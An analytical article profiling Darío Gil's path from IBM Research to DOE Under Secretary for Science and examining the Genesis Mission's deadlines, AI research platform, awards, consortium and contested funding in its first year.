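# Darío Gil: from IBM Research to the Department of Energy and the Genesis Mission

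## Who is Darío Gil, and how did he get from IBM Research to the Department of Energy?

Darío Gil is a Spanish-born electrical engineer who has been Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy (DOE) since 26 September 2025. The department funds much of the country's research in the physical sciences. Gil previously worked at IBM for 22 years and, from 2019, directed IBM Research, the company's laboratory. He also chaired the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation. Since November 2025 he has directed the Genesis Mission, a DOE-led programme to speed up research with AI. TIME, in *Darío Gil* (2026), named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI and credited him with helping to design the mission.

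In federal AI policy, officials and legislators mostly scramble to respond after a company releases a powerful model. Gil told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the government should be "much more proactive". His post comes with laboratories, supercomputers and research grants, which give him unusual means to pursue that goal.

### What the Under Secretary controls

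DOE owns 17 National Laboratories, which run supercomputers, particle accelerators and other machines that few universities could afford. Some, including Los Alamos and Sandia, also work on nuclear weapons. The department's Office of Science, with about $8.4 billion in fiscal 2026, is the largest federal funder of basic physical science. Its programmes cover advanced computing, fusion, nuclear and particle physics, the chemistry and materials research behind energy technology, and parts of biology and environmental science.

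Congress created Gil's post in 2005 to give the Secretary of Energy a science adviser who would also oversee research and development. The law calls for someone with an extensive background in science or engineering who can manage civilian research, but it is less specific about which programmes that person manages. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico explained at Gil's confirmation hearing that each Secretary can move programmes between this post and the older one of Under Secretary of Energy (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Griffith and Gil Nominations*, 2026). Jennifer Granholm, Secretary under President Biden, put the applied energy programmes and the Office of Science under a single Under Secretary. Her successor, Chris Wright, kept that arrangement for some months, then announced a new structure on 20 November 2025. *DOE Releases Updated Agency Structure and Organization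 Chart* (McDonald, Hantson and colleagues, 2025) connects the change with the president's "energy dominance" agenda.

Gil now oversees five offices and 13 of the department's 17 laboratories, according to the Department of Energy's *Office of the Under Secretary for Science*. Besides the Office of Science, he has separate offices for fusion, for AI and quantum technology, for bringing new technology to market, and for strategy and planning. Other descriptions of the job give different numbers of laboratories. Hill Heat's *Nominations of Wells Griffith to be Under Secretary of Energy* (2025) notes that the Office of Science alone manages ten, while the committee's chairman, Mike Lee of Utah, spoke at the hearing as if all 17 would come under Gil. Thirteen is the right figure for his line of command, but the Genesis Mission draws on all 17 laboratories and so extends his influence to the other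 four.

The Department of Energy's *Delegation Order No. S1-DEL-S4-2025* (2025) delegates to Gil the Secretary's power to create, alter, merge or close units at the second tier or below in the programmes assigned to him. Congress appropriates the money, however, and Gil told Axios that his efforts would outlast the present administration only if lawmakers put more money into research and wrote the Genesis Mission into law.

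### From nanotechnology to IBM Research

Gil came to California from Spain as an exchange student for his last year of high school and stayed in the United States. He earned an engineering degree at Stevens Institute of Technology in 1998 and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2003, specialising in nanostructures, which are measured in billionths of a metre. He had to learn quantum mechanics because it governs matter at that scale, and he told senators that this was how he first came across the idea of quantum information.

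Gil joined IBM Research right after his doctorate. He later served as its vice president of AI and quantum computing and as its chief operating officer, according to nanoHUB, a website for nanotechnology researchers. In 2019 he became the laboratory's twelfth director, leading more than 3,000 researchers. When Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (2024) appointed him to its board, it said his responsibilities included AI, semiconductors, quantum computing and hybrid cloud, IBM's term for combining a customer's own computers with rented ones.

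The director of a laboratory that size approves far more than he invents, and short biographies of Gil tend to blur the difference. The achievement most often associated with him came three years before he became director, in May 2016, when his team put online the first quantum computer that outsiders could use through the cloud. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 where an ordinary bit holds one or the other, and this should make it enormously faster on certain problems. In *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community*, Gil (2025) argues that quantum computing started to become an industry with that launch. He told the Senate committee that by April 2025 IBM had built 80 quantum computers since the first.

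He led that effort, but others can claim much of the credit. In the staff email announcing Gil's successor, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna (2025, *IBM Names New Director of IBM Research*), credits the new director, Jay Gambetta, with advancing the company's quantum roadmap over the past decade, from fundamental science to systems and software that customers already use. Krishna thanks Gil warmly but much less specifically, saying he "guided Research to make great strides in AI, quantum, semiconductors, and hybrid cloud" without naming a product or result in any of the four. The National Academy of Engineering, which elected Gil a member, cited the advancement and practical use of AI and quantum computing, thus recognizing the application of technology as much as its discovery. In an interview with Issues in Science and Technology, *The currency of power is increasingly becoming science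 and technology* (2025), Gil mentions the laboratory's more than 100,000 scientific publications and six Nobel laureates, but these totals are weak evidence of his own contribution because they cover nearly 80 years, and he was in charge for about six.

Gil's personal role is clearer in IBM's joint ventures with other institutions. DOE's biography calls him "the force behind the creation" of four of them, including the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which does fundamental AI research and which he co-chaired, and the AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and other bodies that promotes open development of AI. The Alliance's aim fits Gil's public support for open-source model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), particularly in government research, which Nextgov/FCW's *Trump taps IBM's Darío Gil for Energy's undersecretary for science and innovation* (2025) reports.

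Of Gil's past ventures, the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium most resembles his present work. Early in the pandemic, researchers needed very large computers to simulate the virus. The consortium pooled computing time on machines owned by the federal government, companies, universities and some foreign partners, and gave it to scientists for free. Gil told Issues in Science and Technology that he "helped co-start" the consortium, a more modest claim than DOE's.

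Two more ideas grew out of the consortium. The first was a National Strategic Computing Reserve, which would hold computing capacity for emergencies, much as the country holds oil. The second was the International Science Reserve, a network of scientists who volunteer in advance to help in a crisis. Gil and the New York Academy of Sciences turned the second idea into an organisation, which had 15,000 members at the time of the interview. Gil liked that it needed no building, and described its members as having two identities, as employees of IBM or a university on most days and as reservists when needed.

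Before he entered government, Gil had already run a small-scale arrangement in which federal laboratories, companies and universities lent their machines to a common purpose. It worked in an emergency, with a single urgent subject and donors who were happy to give. The consortium's experience doesn't show whether companies will be as generous to a permanent programme in which they also have products to sell.

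### Science adviser and chair of the National Science Board

Gil's route into government began in President Trump's first term, when he joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. He led its working group on "Industries of the Future", which focused on semiconductors, AI and quantum computing, and argued there for more federal investment in new technologies. Trump then nominated him to the National Science Board, which he joined in 2020.

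The National Science Board has 24 members, appointed by the president. Under a 1950 law, it governs the NSF, which funds basic research across most fields at American universities, and advises Congress and the president on science and education policy. Gil first chaired its committee on external engagement and a subcommittee on technology, innovation and partnerships. According to the National Science Foundation's *National Science Board elects first industry leader in 30 years*, the subcommittee worked with the agency on its first new directorate in three decades. In May 2024 the members elected Gil chair for two years. He was the first person working in industry to be elected chair in more than 30 years. One of his few predecessors from industry, the physicist Lewis Branscomb, had also come from IBM. McKenzie (2024) reports in *NSF Board Elects IBM Executive as New Chair* that eight of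 the 24 seats were empty at the time.

As chair, he pressed two causes. One was cooperation between government, business, universities and philanthropy. American science policy since 1945 has drawn on a report by Vannevar Bush, *Science: The Endless Frontier*, which argued for federal support of research in peacetime. In an editorial, Gil and a co-author called Bush's model "increasingly irrelevant". When Issues in Science and Technology asked about the phrase, he said they had wanted "to shake the tree a little bit". His argument rests on a change in who pays for research. Of the roughly $800 billion that Americans spent on research and development each year, businesses spent about $600 billion, twice as much as 15 years earlier. Federal agencies have ways to coordinate with one another, he said, but companies, foundations, states and universities have no comparable way to combine their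 money behind one goal.

In the same interview, Gil called federal support for research an "indispensable foundation", and he has not argued that business should replace it. A year later, he wrote to DOE staff that Bush's plan was "an unquestionable success" that suited a different era. The argument's weakness is that the business total covers all research and development, much of it work on products. Its size alone does not show that companies will pay for the exploratory science that governments fund.

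Gil's other cause was education. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, teachers and training in science and foreign languages. Gil wanted a "National Defense Education Act 2.0", in which the federal government would match state and local spending on programmes that already worked, invest directly in students and teachers of science and mathematics, and give companies incentives to join in, with apprenticeships for people later in their careers. He said schooling before university was the area "blinking red". At his Senate hearing he said that the pandemic had wiped out 20 years of progress in eighth-grade mathematics scores, and that getting young people into science was the most important thing for the country to work on.

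The proposal had not been adopted when Gil left. He had called it the beginning of a conversation with policymakers, and in April 2025 he was still asking Congress to take it up. By then he was seeking a post that would give him little say over schools.

Both causes rested on his belief, repeated in almost every setting, that technology now matters as much between countries as trade or military alliances. He used nearly the same words when he joined the board of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the interview he went further and suggested that someone should invent a "NATO of science and technology", through which allies could settle export controls and other limits on sharing. He wanted basic science to stay as international as possible and saw the limits as applying to technology, though he granted that the two are intertwined. Gil was still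 chair of the National Science Board at his hearing on 10 April 2025. He left that year, after five years as a member and before his two-year term as chair ended.

### Nomination and confirmation

Trump announced Gil's nomination on 16 January 2025, four days before returning to office, and called him "a brilliant businessman and scientist". It was the third time Trump had chosen Gil for a federal role. Axios' *Trump names IBM's Darío Gil for science post* (2025) noted that DOE both researches AI and has to deal with the electricity that data centres consume.

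The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources held a hearing on 10 April for Gil and Preston Wells Griffith, the nominee for Under Secretary of Energy. Lee asked Gil how he would protect the laboratories from Chinese espionage. Gil called China "a very bad actor in this space" and said he had dealt with the theft of semiconductor and quantum technology at IBM. He promised to work with the committee on better protection but did not name any measures.

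He was more specific about quantum computing. When Maria Cantwell of Washington asked whether he supported renewing the National Quantum Initiative, the federal quantum research programme, he said nobody would be more enthusiastic, but he wanted something bolder. DOE buys its supercomputers by setting a performance target, a price and a delivery date, and he wanted it to buy a "quantum-centric supercomputer" the same way. In written answers, he set the end of the decade as the deadline for a machine that corrects its own errors. Today's quantum computers can't do this well enough for long calculations.

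Much of the hearing concerned money that DOE had already stopped paying. The new administration had cut staff and frozen grants and loans, and both parties complained. Portuondo (2025), in *Murkowski grills DOE picks on frozen infrastructure funding*, describes how Lisa Murkowski, a Republican from Alaska, pushed Griffith to release funds from the 2021 infrastructure law. Heinrich, the senior Democrat, asked both men whether only Congress could take back money the government had committed. Gil replied that he was "absolutely committed" to following the law and Congress's directions on appropriated funds, but he stopped short of an explicit yes. McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Science Nominee Bullish on AI, Quantum, and Fusion*, gives a reason for the senators' wariness. Wright had offered similar assurances at his own hearing, and Democrats were already accusing him of breaking them.

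Heinrich also asked Gil to promise not to reduce staff or capacity for open science, meaning research that laboratories publish freely. Gil replied that the director of Sandia had told him open science was a small fraction of the laboratory's budget but almost its most important part, because it attracted the people the weapons work needed. Gil then gave his "total commitment" to the importance of open science, but did not say he would protect jobs.

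Senators pressed Gil harder in their written questions. Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, cited $37 million of suspended research at Argonne National Laboratory and a $7 million electricity-grid project at Lawrence Livermore that had lost its funding. In the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Questions for the Record Submitted to Dr. Dario Gil* (2025), Gil replies that he is "not aware of any specific plans to freeze or suspend funding" and praises the laboratories, though Wyden had asked about suspensions that had already happened. The exchange gave senators little idea of what Gil would do if the White House wanted to cut research he valued, although he did not yet work at the department and nominees seldom criticise the administration that picked them. He answered more fully on open access, writing that results from the laboratories should stay broadly available where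 that helps innovation and competition, but that DOE should protect work on critical technologies from adversaries such as China.

Gil's long career at IBM raised the question of conflicts of interest. Lee asked the committee's standard question, whether the nominee knew of any holdings that could create a conflict or the appearance of one, and Gil answered "No." The Office of Government Ethics lists three certificates of divestiture in his name, which let officials postpone capital gains tax on assets they sell to comply with ethics rules. The list includes hundreds of other officials and does not name the assets, so it does not show whether Gil sold IBM shares. Any IBM holdings would be relevant because the company is a partner in the Genesis Mission.

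The Senate did not confirm him until 18 September, when it voted 51 to 47 for a block of nominees that, ExecutiveGov reported, included dozens of other people. The narrow margin is therefore weak evidence of what senators thought of Gil. He took the oath on 26 September, and Gambetta took over IBM Research on 1 October.

Eight weeks later, on 24 November, Trump signed the order that created the Genesis Mission. Four days later, Gil wrote to the staff of DOE and the laboratories as Under Secretary and the mission's new director. He said that the wartime atomic bomb project had relied on government direction and secrecy, and that the new effort would depend on partners outside government. He told staff to expect to work with "an urgency that will feel deeply uncomfortable".

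## What is the Genesis Mission, and what did it produce in its first year?

Under the Genesis Mission, DOE is connecting AI systems to the government's scientific data, supercomputers and laboratories. Executive Order 14363 of 24 November 2025 (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025) makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for the work inside DOE and allows him to put a senior political appointee in charge of daily operations. Secretary Wright gave that job to Gil. The president's science adviser provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies, so Gil runs the mission day to day but does not have authority over everyone who takes part.

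### The order's deadlines

An executive order can assign work to agencies, but it can't give them new money or legal powers, as Sokhansanj and Arnold point out in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (2025). This one mostly sets tasks, with deadlines that it counts in days from the signing. On the calendar they fall as follows:

| Due | Task for the Secretary of Energy |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 science and technology challenges of national importance |
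| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available to the mission |
| 24 March 2026 | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add data from outside DOE |
| 22 July 2026 | Review laboratories and production plants where AI could direct the work |
| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Report to the president on progress, and again every year |

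DOE produced the list of challenges the order asked for. It published 26 in mid-February, according to Cummings (2026), in *DOE Unveils 26 AI Challenges Under Genesis Mission, Signs 24 Partners*. That date fits the order's schedule, which required DOE to send the list to the White House in January and then gave the White House 30 days to review and expand it.

Whether DOE met the August deadline is harder to judge. The order told the Secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, while Gil had told FedScoop that DOE would show a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that people can use, during 2026. In July, DOE gave the platform's first public demonstration, but it played a recording (Bordoloi, 2026). That probably met the order's loose requirement, but it is weak evidence that researchers could already do their work on the system.

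Outsiders can check little else, because the order doesn't require DOE to publish its inventories, plans or annual report. Early in the year, the department said it would deliver the mission's goals "on an ongoing basis", in the words of FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*.

### From 26 challenges to 33

The mission directs its projects at a set of research problems called the National Science and Technology Challenges. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, summarises the first 26. They include developing a physics model that learns from both particle collisions and surveys of the cosmos, constructing buildings more cheaply, designing nuclear weapons faster, and digitising eighty years of paper records from nuclear research. Most grew out of the laboratories' existing projects.

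A few of the challenges have numerical targets, though most of IFP's summaries contain no numbers. For nuclear energy, DOE wants to build at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. For the electricity grid, it wants decisions 20 to 100 times faster and an improvement of at least 10% in cost and reliability.

The list grew to 33 when other agencies joined and added their own problems, in fields including biomedical research and space exploration. Sources differ on the number of agencies. GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* counts "more than 15". *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) gave "around 15" on 23 November. A day later, the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) gave 20, the department's latest official count. The lower figure may date from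 the summer. The total also depends on what counts as an agency. GovCIO, for example, lists the National Institute of Standards and Technology separately, although it is part of the Department of Commerce.

### How the platform is supposed to work

The American Science and Security Platform would connect all this. Gil calls the idea "an internet of science". The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* prematurely describes it as "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built". The design is a loop in which AI proposes something, a simulation or an experiment tests it, and the result improves the AI.

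A good example is GridFM 2.0, an electricity grid project led by Brookhaven National Laboratory. Its aim is to simulate up to 1 billion grid scenarios in 24 hours so that planners can expand the grid faster and at lower cost. DOE's fact sheet doesn't include the method, but the platform's general design suggests how the project would work.

The work would start with data on grid scenarios. A scenario is one possible state of the grid, including the demand in each place, the amount of wind, and which power stations and lines are in service. The records that describe these states come from many organisations in many formats. To make them AI-ready, people have to clean and label them, put them into a common format and note where each came from. According to slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026), one of the mission's five technical teams is responsible for this.

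The next step is to train an AI model. Conventional software calculates the flow of power in each scenario by solving equations, which is accurate but slow. Researchers can run that software on many scenarios and train the model on the results until it predicts the answer directly. A model that replaces a slow simulation in this way is called a surrogate model. A scientific foundation model is broader. Researchers train it on a large body of scientific data and then adapt it to many tasks. Running a billion scenarios in a day means running about 11,600 every second, which is plausible only for a model that skips most of the equations.

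AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps and use other software, would then decide what to try. For the electric grid, an agent might propose a new power line, run millions of scenarios to see whether it prevents blackouts, and try another location if it doesn't.

Then someone has to check the answers. If the model were wrong in one scenario out of 10,000, a billion scenarios would contain 100,000 mistakes, and the dangerous ones are those where it fails to predict a blackout. Planners would rerun the worrying cases in the slow, accurate software. In chemistry or biology, the check could be an experiment in an automated laboratory. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory opened one in December 2025 for microbes that live without oxygen. The corrected results then go back into the training data, and the loop starts again.

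Researchers have worked this way before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a team used AI and simulation to develop and test possible antibodies faster. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific* presents that work as an early example of the method. Gil told the House Science Committee in December 2025 that DOE had already built some workflows in which supercomputers run experiments and act on the results by themselves. The mission is new in that it offers the whole loop to thousands of researchers in dozens of fields.

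None of the GridFM figures is a result yet, and Prometheus has no results yet either. DOE describes both projects in the future tense. In Prometheus, Idaho National Laboratory and its partners, 32 organisations in all, plan to use AI at every stage of a nuclear plant's life, from design and licensing to operation.

Data, the first part of the loop, is currently the weakest. Gil told the committee that "the data is the heart of the equation" and that someone would have to prepare it "discipline by discipline and field by field". Almost a year later, he told Wilkinson that making existing datasets AI-ready would still take "a huge amount of effort". IFP notes that some fields lack the data or the instruments that AI would need.

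DOE's approach is to make datasets compatible without telling scientists how to work. "We do not standardize science," the computer scientist Gina Tourassi says in Oakland's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*. She wants researchers to find one another's data easily and to stop rebuilding the same tools. This avoids disputes with each discipline over its practices, but it leaves much of the data cleaning to the people who collected the data, who may get little credit.

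### Projects and awards

DOE made the first awards, totaling $320 million, within three weeks of the order. Argonne received $30 million for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which is to build self-improving AI models for science and engineering. Four laboratories shared $40 million for the American Science Cloud, which will store models and data and distribute them to researchers. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, found that DOE had opened some of the competitions for these awards in 2024, before the mission existed.

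The main competition came in March 2026, when DOE offered $293 million for projects on 21 challenges. More than 5,000 proposals arrived in six weeks, and roughly one in 17 succeeded. Gil told Axios that the number of proposals was about two and a half times DOE's previous record, while the fact sheet says it was twice the record.

The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 selections in July. Universities lead 168 of them, National Laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. According to the announcement, selection doesn't commit DOE to funding a project, because each team still has to negotiate terms.

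Most of the July projects are in Phase I, which is for small teams. Phase II is for larger teams and longer projects. Wilkinson reported that DOE had allocated $250 million by July, including $60 million for one three-year nuclear project, probably Prometheus. The other 277 projects averaged less than $700,000 each, and since a few of those were also Phase II, a typical Phase I award must be even smaller. In October DOE added six Phase I projects and 12 Phase II projects, with the Phase II projects worth $159 million, or about $13 million each.

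The July and October announcements add up to 296 projects, one short of DOE's total of 297. The funding comes to about $409 million, well above the $293 million offered in March, so either DOE added funds or the totals cover different years.

The October projects show how varied the work is. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems gets money for a detailed computer replica of its experimental fusion machine. A team at the University of California San Diego will make a database of RNA structures five times larger, so that others can train models on it. ("Super Intelligence" is DOE's new name for artificial intelligence, and by itself it doesn't mean AI that surpasses humans.)

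At least one project has produced a physical object, a test vehicle called Aires Tide. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, announced it in June. NNSA (2026) says that AI, supercomputing and 3D printing took it from design to flight testing much faster and more cheaply than usual. Because the agency credits all three together, it's hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI.

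### A supercomputer, a consortium and a treaty partner

The mission's first new supercomputer is Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It has more than 4,000 graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing. According to Oak Ridge's *The Genesis Mission*, it entered the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in 14th place on 16 November 2026. DOE counts bringing Lux online in less than a year as a success. Oak Ridge's *ORNL, AMD and HPE deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers, Discovery and Lux* gave early 2026 as the original target, and by July the chip maker AMD expected funded projects to start on it in October. Lux was therefore several months behind its original schedule, though still quick for a government supercomputer. A larger machine, Discovery, is to follow.

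Researchers can also now use the platform to reach commercial AI models, simulation agents and laboratory datasets in one place. According to the Department of Energy, more than 450 people attended a hackathon to start integrating their own work into it, and the department has released a public set of tools and guidance for building AI systems. Argonne National Laboratory is preparing Genesis-Science-1, a model whose weights anyone will be able to download. This continues Gil's earlier support for open models, and Argonne argues that open weights matter for institutions that need to run a model on their own machines.

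The companies joined through the Genesis Mission Consortium. Members contribute computing time, AI models or expertise, and in return get access to DOE's data, staff and facilities. Twenty-four organisations had signed agreements by February, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA. Gil put the number at about 40 in July and about 70 in November. The value of their commitments rose from $800 million in July to $2.4 billion in October (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026), and then to $2.5 billion. Companies have given far more than the experience of Gil's pandemic consortium could have guaranteed, but mostly in credits and access to their own products, which also introduces thousands of scientists to those products.

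In June 2026 Japan became the mission's first foreign partner, in an agreement worth $1 billion according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. Laboratories in the two countries have formed working groups on some of the challenges. The partnership is much narrower than the "NATO of science and technology" that Gil once suggested, but it follows the same idea of sharing technology among allies.

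In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Gil promised quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion power plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade. The quantum date is earlier than the one he gave the Senate in 2025, the end of the decade. In September 2026, DOE opened a competition to build such a quantum computer.

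### Too many goals?

IFP supports the mission and wants Congress to fund it, but thinks DOE is attempting too much. "The Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26," it points out. It also sees the mission as two different programmes under one name. One is a platform for all scientists, which needs tools that work across every laboratory. The other is a set of challenges, such as cleaning up nuclear waste, that each need the people and records of one or two sites. IFP wants Gil's office to decide which programme comes first and then choose a few outcomes that the public can understand.

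DOE instead added seven challenges. In answer to the second point, DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* calls the challenges "stress tests" for the platform, meaning they are used to find out whether the common tools work. That is a reasonable way to develop software, but it doesn't require 33 tests at once, and it doesn't help Congress tell which of them matter most.

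IFP concedes that there is a political reason for the breadth. A short list would favour some laboratories over others, and members of Congress from the losing states might vote against the funding. Gil needs their votes, so he has good reason to keep every laboratory involved, even if a narrower programme would be better for the science.

### Can anyone measure a doubling?

The mission's best-known goal, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, comes from DOE, not the executive order. DOE was using it by December 2025. Doubling in ten years requires sustained growth of about 7.2% a year, and tracking that growth would mean deciding what to count.

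Officials haven't settled on what should double. DOE usually refers to American science as a whole. In Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, Gil applies the goal to "America's trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine". Businesses do most of that research, and DOE doesn't control their laboratories. If businesses became more productive by buying better AI, the country could reach Gil's target with little help from the Genesis Mission. The mission could also succeed at the National Laboratories but barely raise national productivity.

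When the House committee asked how it should judge progress, Gil offered four measures: computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the ability of AI models to solve problems, and whether scientists adopt them. The first two are inputs, while productivity means output for a given amount of input. Computing capacity also depends on the type of calculation, so DOE could honestly report very different figures for the same machine. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility rates Lux at 40 exaflops (40 billion billion calculations a second) for running AI models with very rough numbers, but at 317 petaflops, less than a hundredth of that, for the precise arithmetic of traditional simulation.

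Gil's other two measures come closer. A model that solves harder scientific problems is at least a better tool, and scientists are unlikely to keep using one that wastes their time. But a laboratory can adopt AI everywhere without making more discoveries, for instance if its experiments remain the slow part.

Measuring a doubling also requires a baseline, and none appears in the order, in Zhang's account of Gil's four measures, or among the headline figures in DOE's anniversary fact sheet. Those figures count projects, institutions, donated computing and a supercomputer. They show that Gil's team organised a great deal in a year, but not whether American science became 7.2% more productive. Counting papers wouldn't settle that either, because AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they contain anything new.

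Progress on the individual challenges should be easier to measure. DOE could time a grid-planning study done the old way, have another team do the same study with GridFM 2.0, and compare the hours and the quality of the plans. It could do this soon, before everyone has switched to the new method and the comparison becomes impossible. People could check the further promise of a 10% improvement in cost and reliability against electricity bills and blackout records, though fuel prices and demand from new data centres will affect those too.

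## Who pays for the Genesis Mission, and does other research lose?

The executive order that created the Genesis Mission provided no money, and Congress hasn't yet given the mission its own budget. Gil has paid for the first year from several sources, which are too different for a total to mean much.

| Source | Sum | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| Budget law of July 2025 | $150 million for DOE and $115 million for NNSA | New, and given once |
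| DOE's research budgets | $293.76 million for the main 2026 competition | Existing appropriations with a new use |
| Other federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Pledges, probably from existing budgets for the most part |
| Companies | $2.5 billion | Computing and AI tools, not cash |

### New money and old

Trump signed the budget law four months before he signed the order. Zhang reports that the law gave DOE $150 million for work on self-improving AI models, mainly cleaning and preparing scientific data, and gave NNSA $115 million to speed up its missions with AI. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, credited the law with "helping to kickstart Genesis" because it paid for some of the $320 million in awards that DOE announced in December 2025. The two sums total $265 million, so the law can't have paid for all the awards. At least part of the rest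 came from AI programmes that DOE had already planned.

DOE funded the main competition, in March 2026, from its ordinary budgets. A presentation by a DOE research director (Stephenson, 2026, in *DOE Office of High Energy & Nuclear Physics Report*) describes the competition's $293.76 million as "prior and current fiscal year funds". The Office of Science ran the competition with five other DOE offices, including those for nuclear energy, the electricity grid and the clean-up of nuclear sites. The new awards used money that Congress had already provided for these offices' work.

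The $5 billion from other agencies is the hardest sum to interpret. Congress has not voted $5 billion for Genesis, so most of the pledge is probably research that the agencies were already funding, or planned to fund, and now count towards the mission. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, mentions the sum alongside the mission's first 278 projects, but it can't be their budget, because DOE had allocated only about $250 million to them.

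The timing supports that reading. On the day the pledge became public, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If the total falls, agencies can spend more on Genesis only by spending less on something else or by relabeling existing work.

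The companies' $2.5 billion in credits and access helps teams that would otherwise have to buy them, but the teams can't use it to pay graduate students or repair accelerators.

### New offices and a merger

DOE reorganised Gil's part of the department while he was looking for this money. In November 2025 it created the Office of Fusion and the Office of AI and Quantum. The American Institute of Physics (AIP), which runs a science policy news service, reported that the fusion industry's trade association had long wanted a separate office and welcomed the change. Gil told the House Science Committee that basic research on fusion and quantum information would stay in the Office of Science, while the new offices would help companies build working fusion power plants and quantum computers.

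Five months later, the new offices were still mainly coordinating others' work. Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, found that DOE had announced no plans to move programmes into them, and that the heads of two divisions of the Office of Science, which was also supplying money, were leading key parts of the Genesis Mission.

In March 2026 DOE announced a more contentious change, the merger of its offices for nuclear physics, which studies atomic nuclei and the particles inside them, and high energy physics, which studies the most basic constituents of matter. The two fields had made separate budget requests since the late 1970s, and McKenzie (2026) warns in *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science* that their different missions and cultures may be hard to combine. DOE had also replaced the Office of Science's six advisory committees with one. Rameika and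 Mantica, in *High Energy and Nuclear Physics (HENP) 101*, put the 2026 budgets at $1.235 billion for high energy physics and $866 million for nuclear physics, together about a quarter of the Office of Science's total.

DOE said it merged the offices for "synergy" between the fields. Another possible reason is that it no longer had enough people to run two offices. In 2025 the administration offered federal employees a deferred resignation, which let them stop working and keep their pay for some months. *What's left of the federal government's energy innovation staff* (Allsup, 2026) covers new government figures on how many took the offer. The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Ongoing DOE Staff Shortages Limit Trump Energy Priorities* (2026) that DOE will fall short of its goals unless it hires more people in the right jobs.

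The March staff chart for high energy physics fits this explanation. All three of the office's divisions had acting directors, including Regina Rameika, who was also running the whole office. Nuclear physics had an acting director too. This is only indirect evidence, because managers might also leave posts unfilled when they know a merger is coming.

### Are physicists paying for Genesis?

The merger itself did not cut any grants, but two weeks later, leaders of the American Physical Society's Division of Nuclear Physics complained to Congress about grant cuts. Their letter, *Support for research in nuclear physics*, says researchers had recently heard that most nuclear physics research budgets would fall by a third in fiscal 2026. The leaders predicted that the cut would leave more than a third of university research groups without funding. A group that loses its DOE grant has few alternatives,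 because DOE provides more than 95% of US funding for nuclear physics research.

The cut was surprising because Congress had just given nuclear physics its highest budget ever, 5% more than the year before. Congress had also told DOE to give priority to running its nuclear physics facilities. According to the letter, DOE was interpreting that instruction in a way that hurt research, and was also taking money from research because the Genesis Mission had no appropriation of its own. The letter still described the community as "excited" about using AI.

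DOE spends a small share of its nuclear physics budget on research. Stephenson's estimates for 2026 are $481 million for facilities, $210 million for research and $175 million for projects such as the Electron-Ion Collider, a machine at Brookhaven that will cost between $1.7 billion and $2.8 billion. Because so much goes to machines, research could lose money even without Genesis. For 2027 the administration asked to cut nuclear physics research by $62.1 million, or about 30%, while keeping the facilities at about 90% of full operation and giving the collider $200 million.

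The estimates don't show how much of the research money went to Genesis, which is the figure that would settle the argument. It would also help to agree on what counts as diversion. Two of the mission's challenges concern particle accelerators and the physics of quarks, so nuclear physicists can compete for Genesis awards. If a nuclear physicist wins one, the money stays in the field but pays for a project built around AI. Physicists whose experiments have little use for AI could lose their grants even if nuclear physics as a whole lost no money.

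In a November 2026 interview with AIP, Gil "pushed back on reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis" (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). In his favour, DOE still funds ordinary grants. In September it opened its yearly competition for basic research, including nuclear physics, with up to $400 million available (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces Up to $400 Million for Basic Research*). That is more than the main Genesis competition offered, but it is a maximum shared among many fields, and the competition opened too late to help groups that lost money in fiscal 2026.

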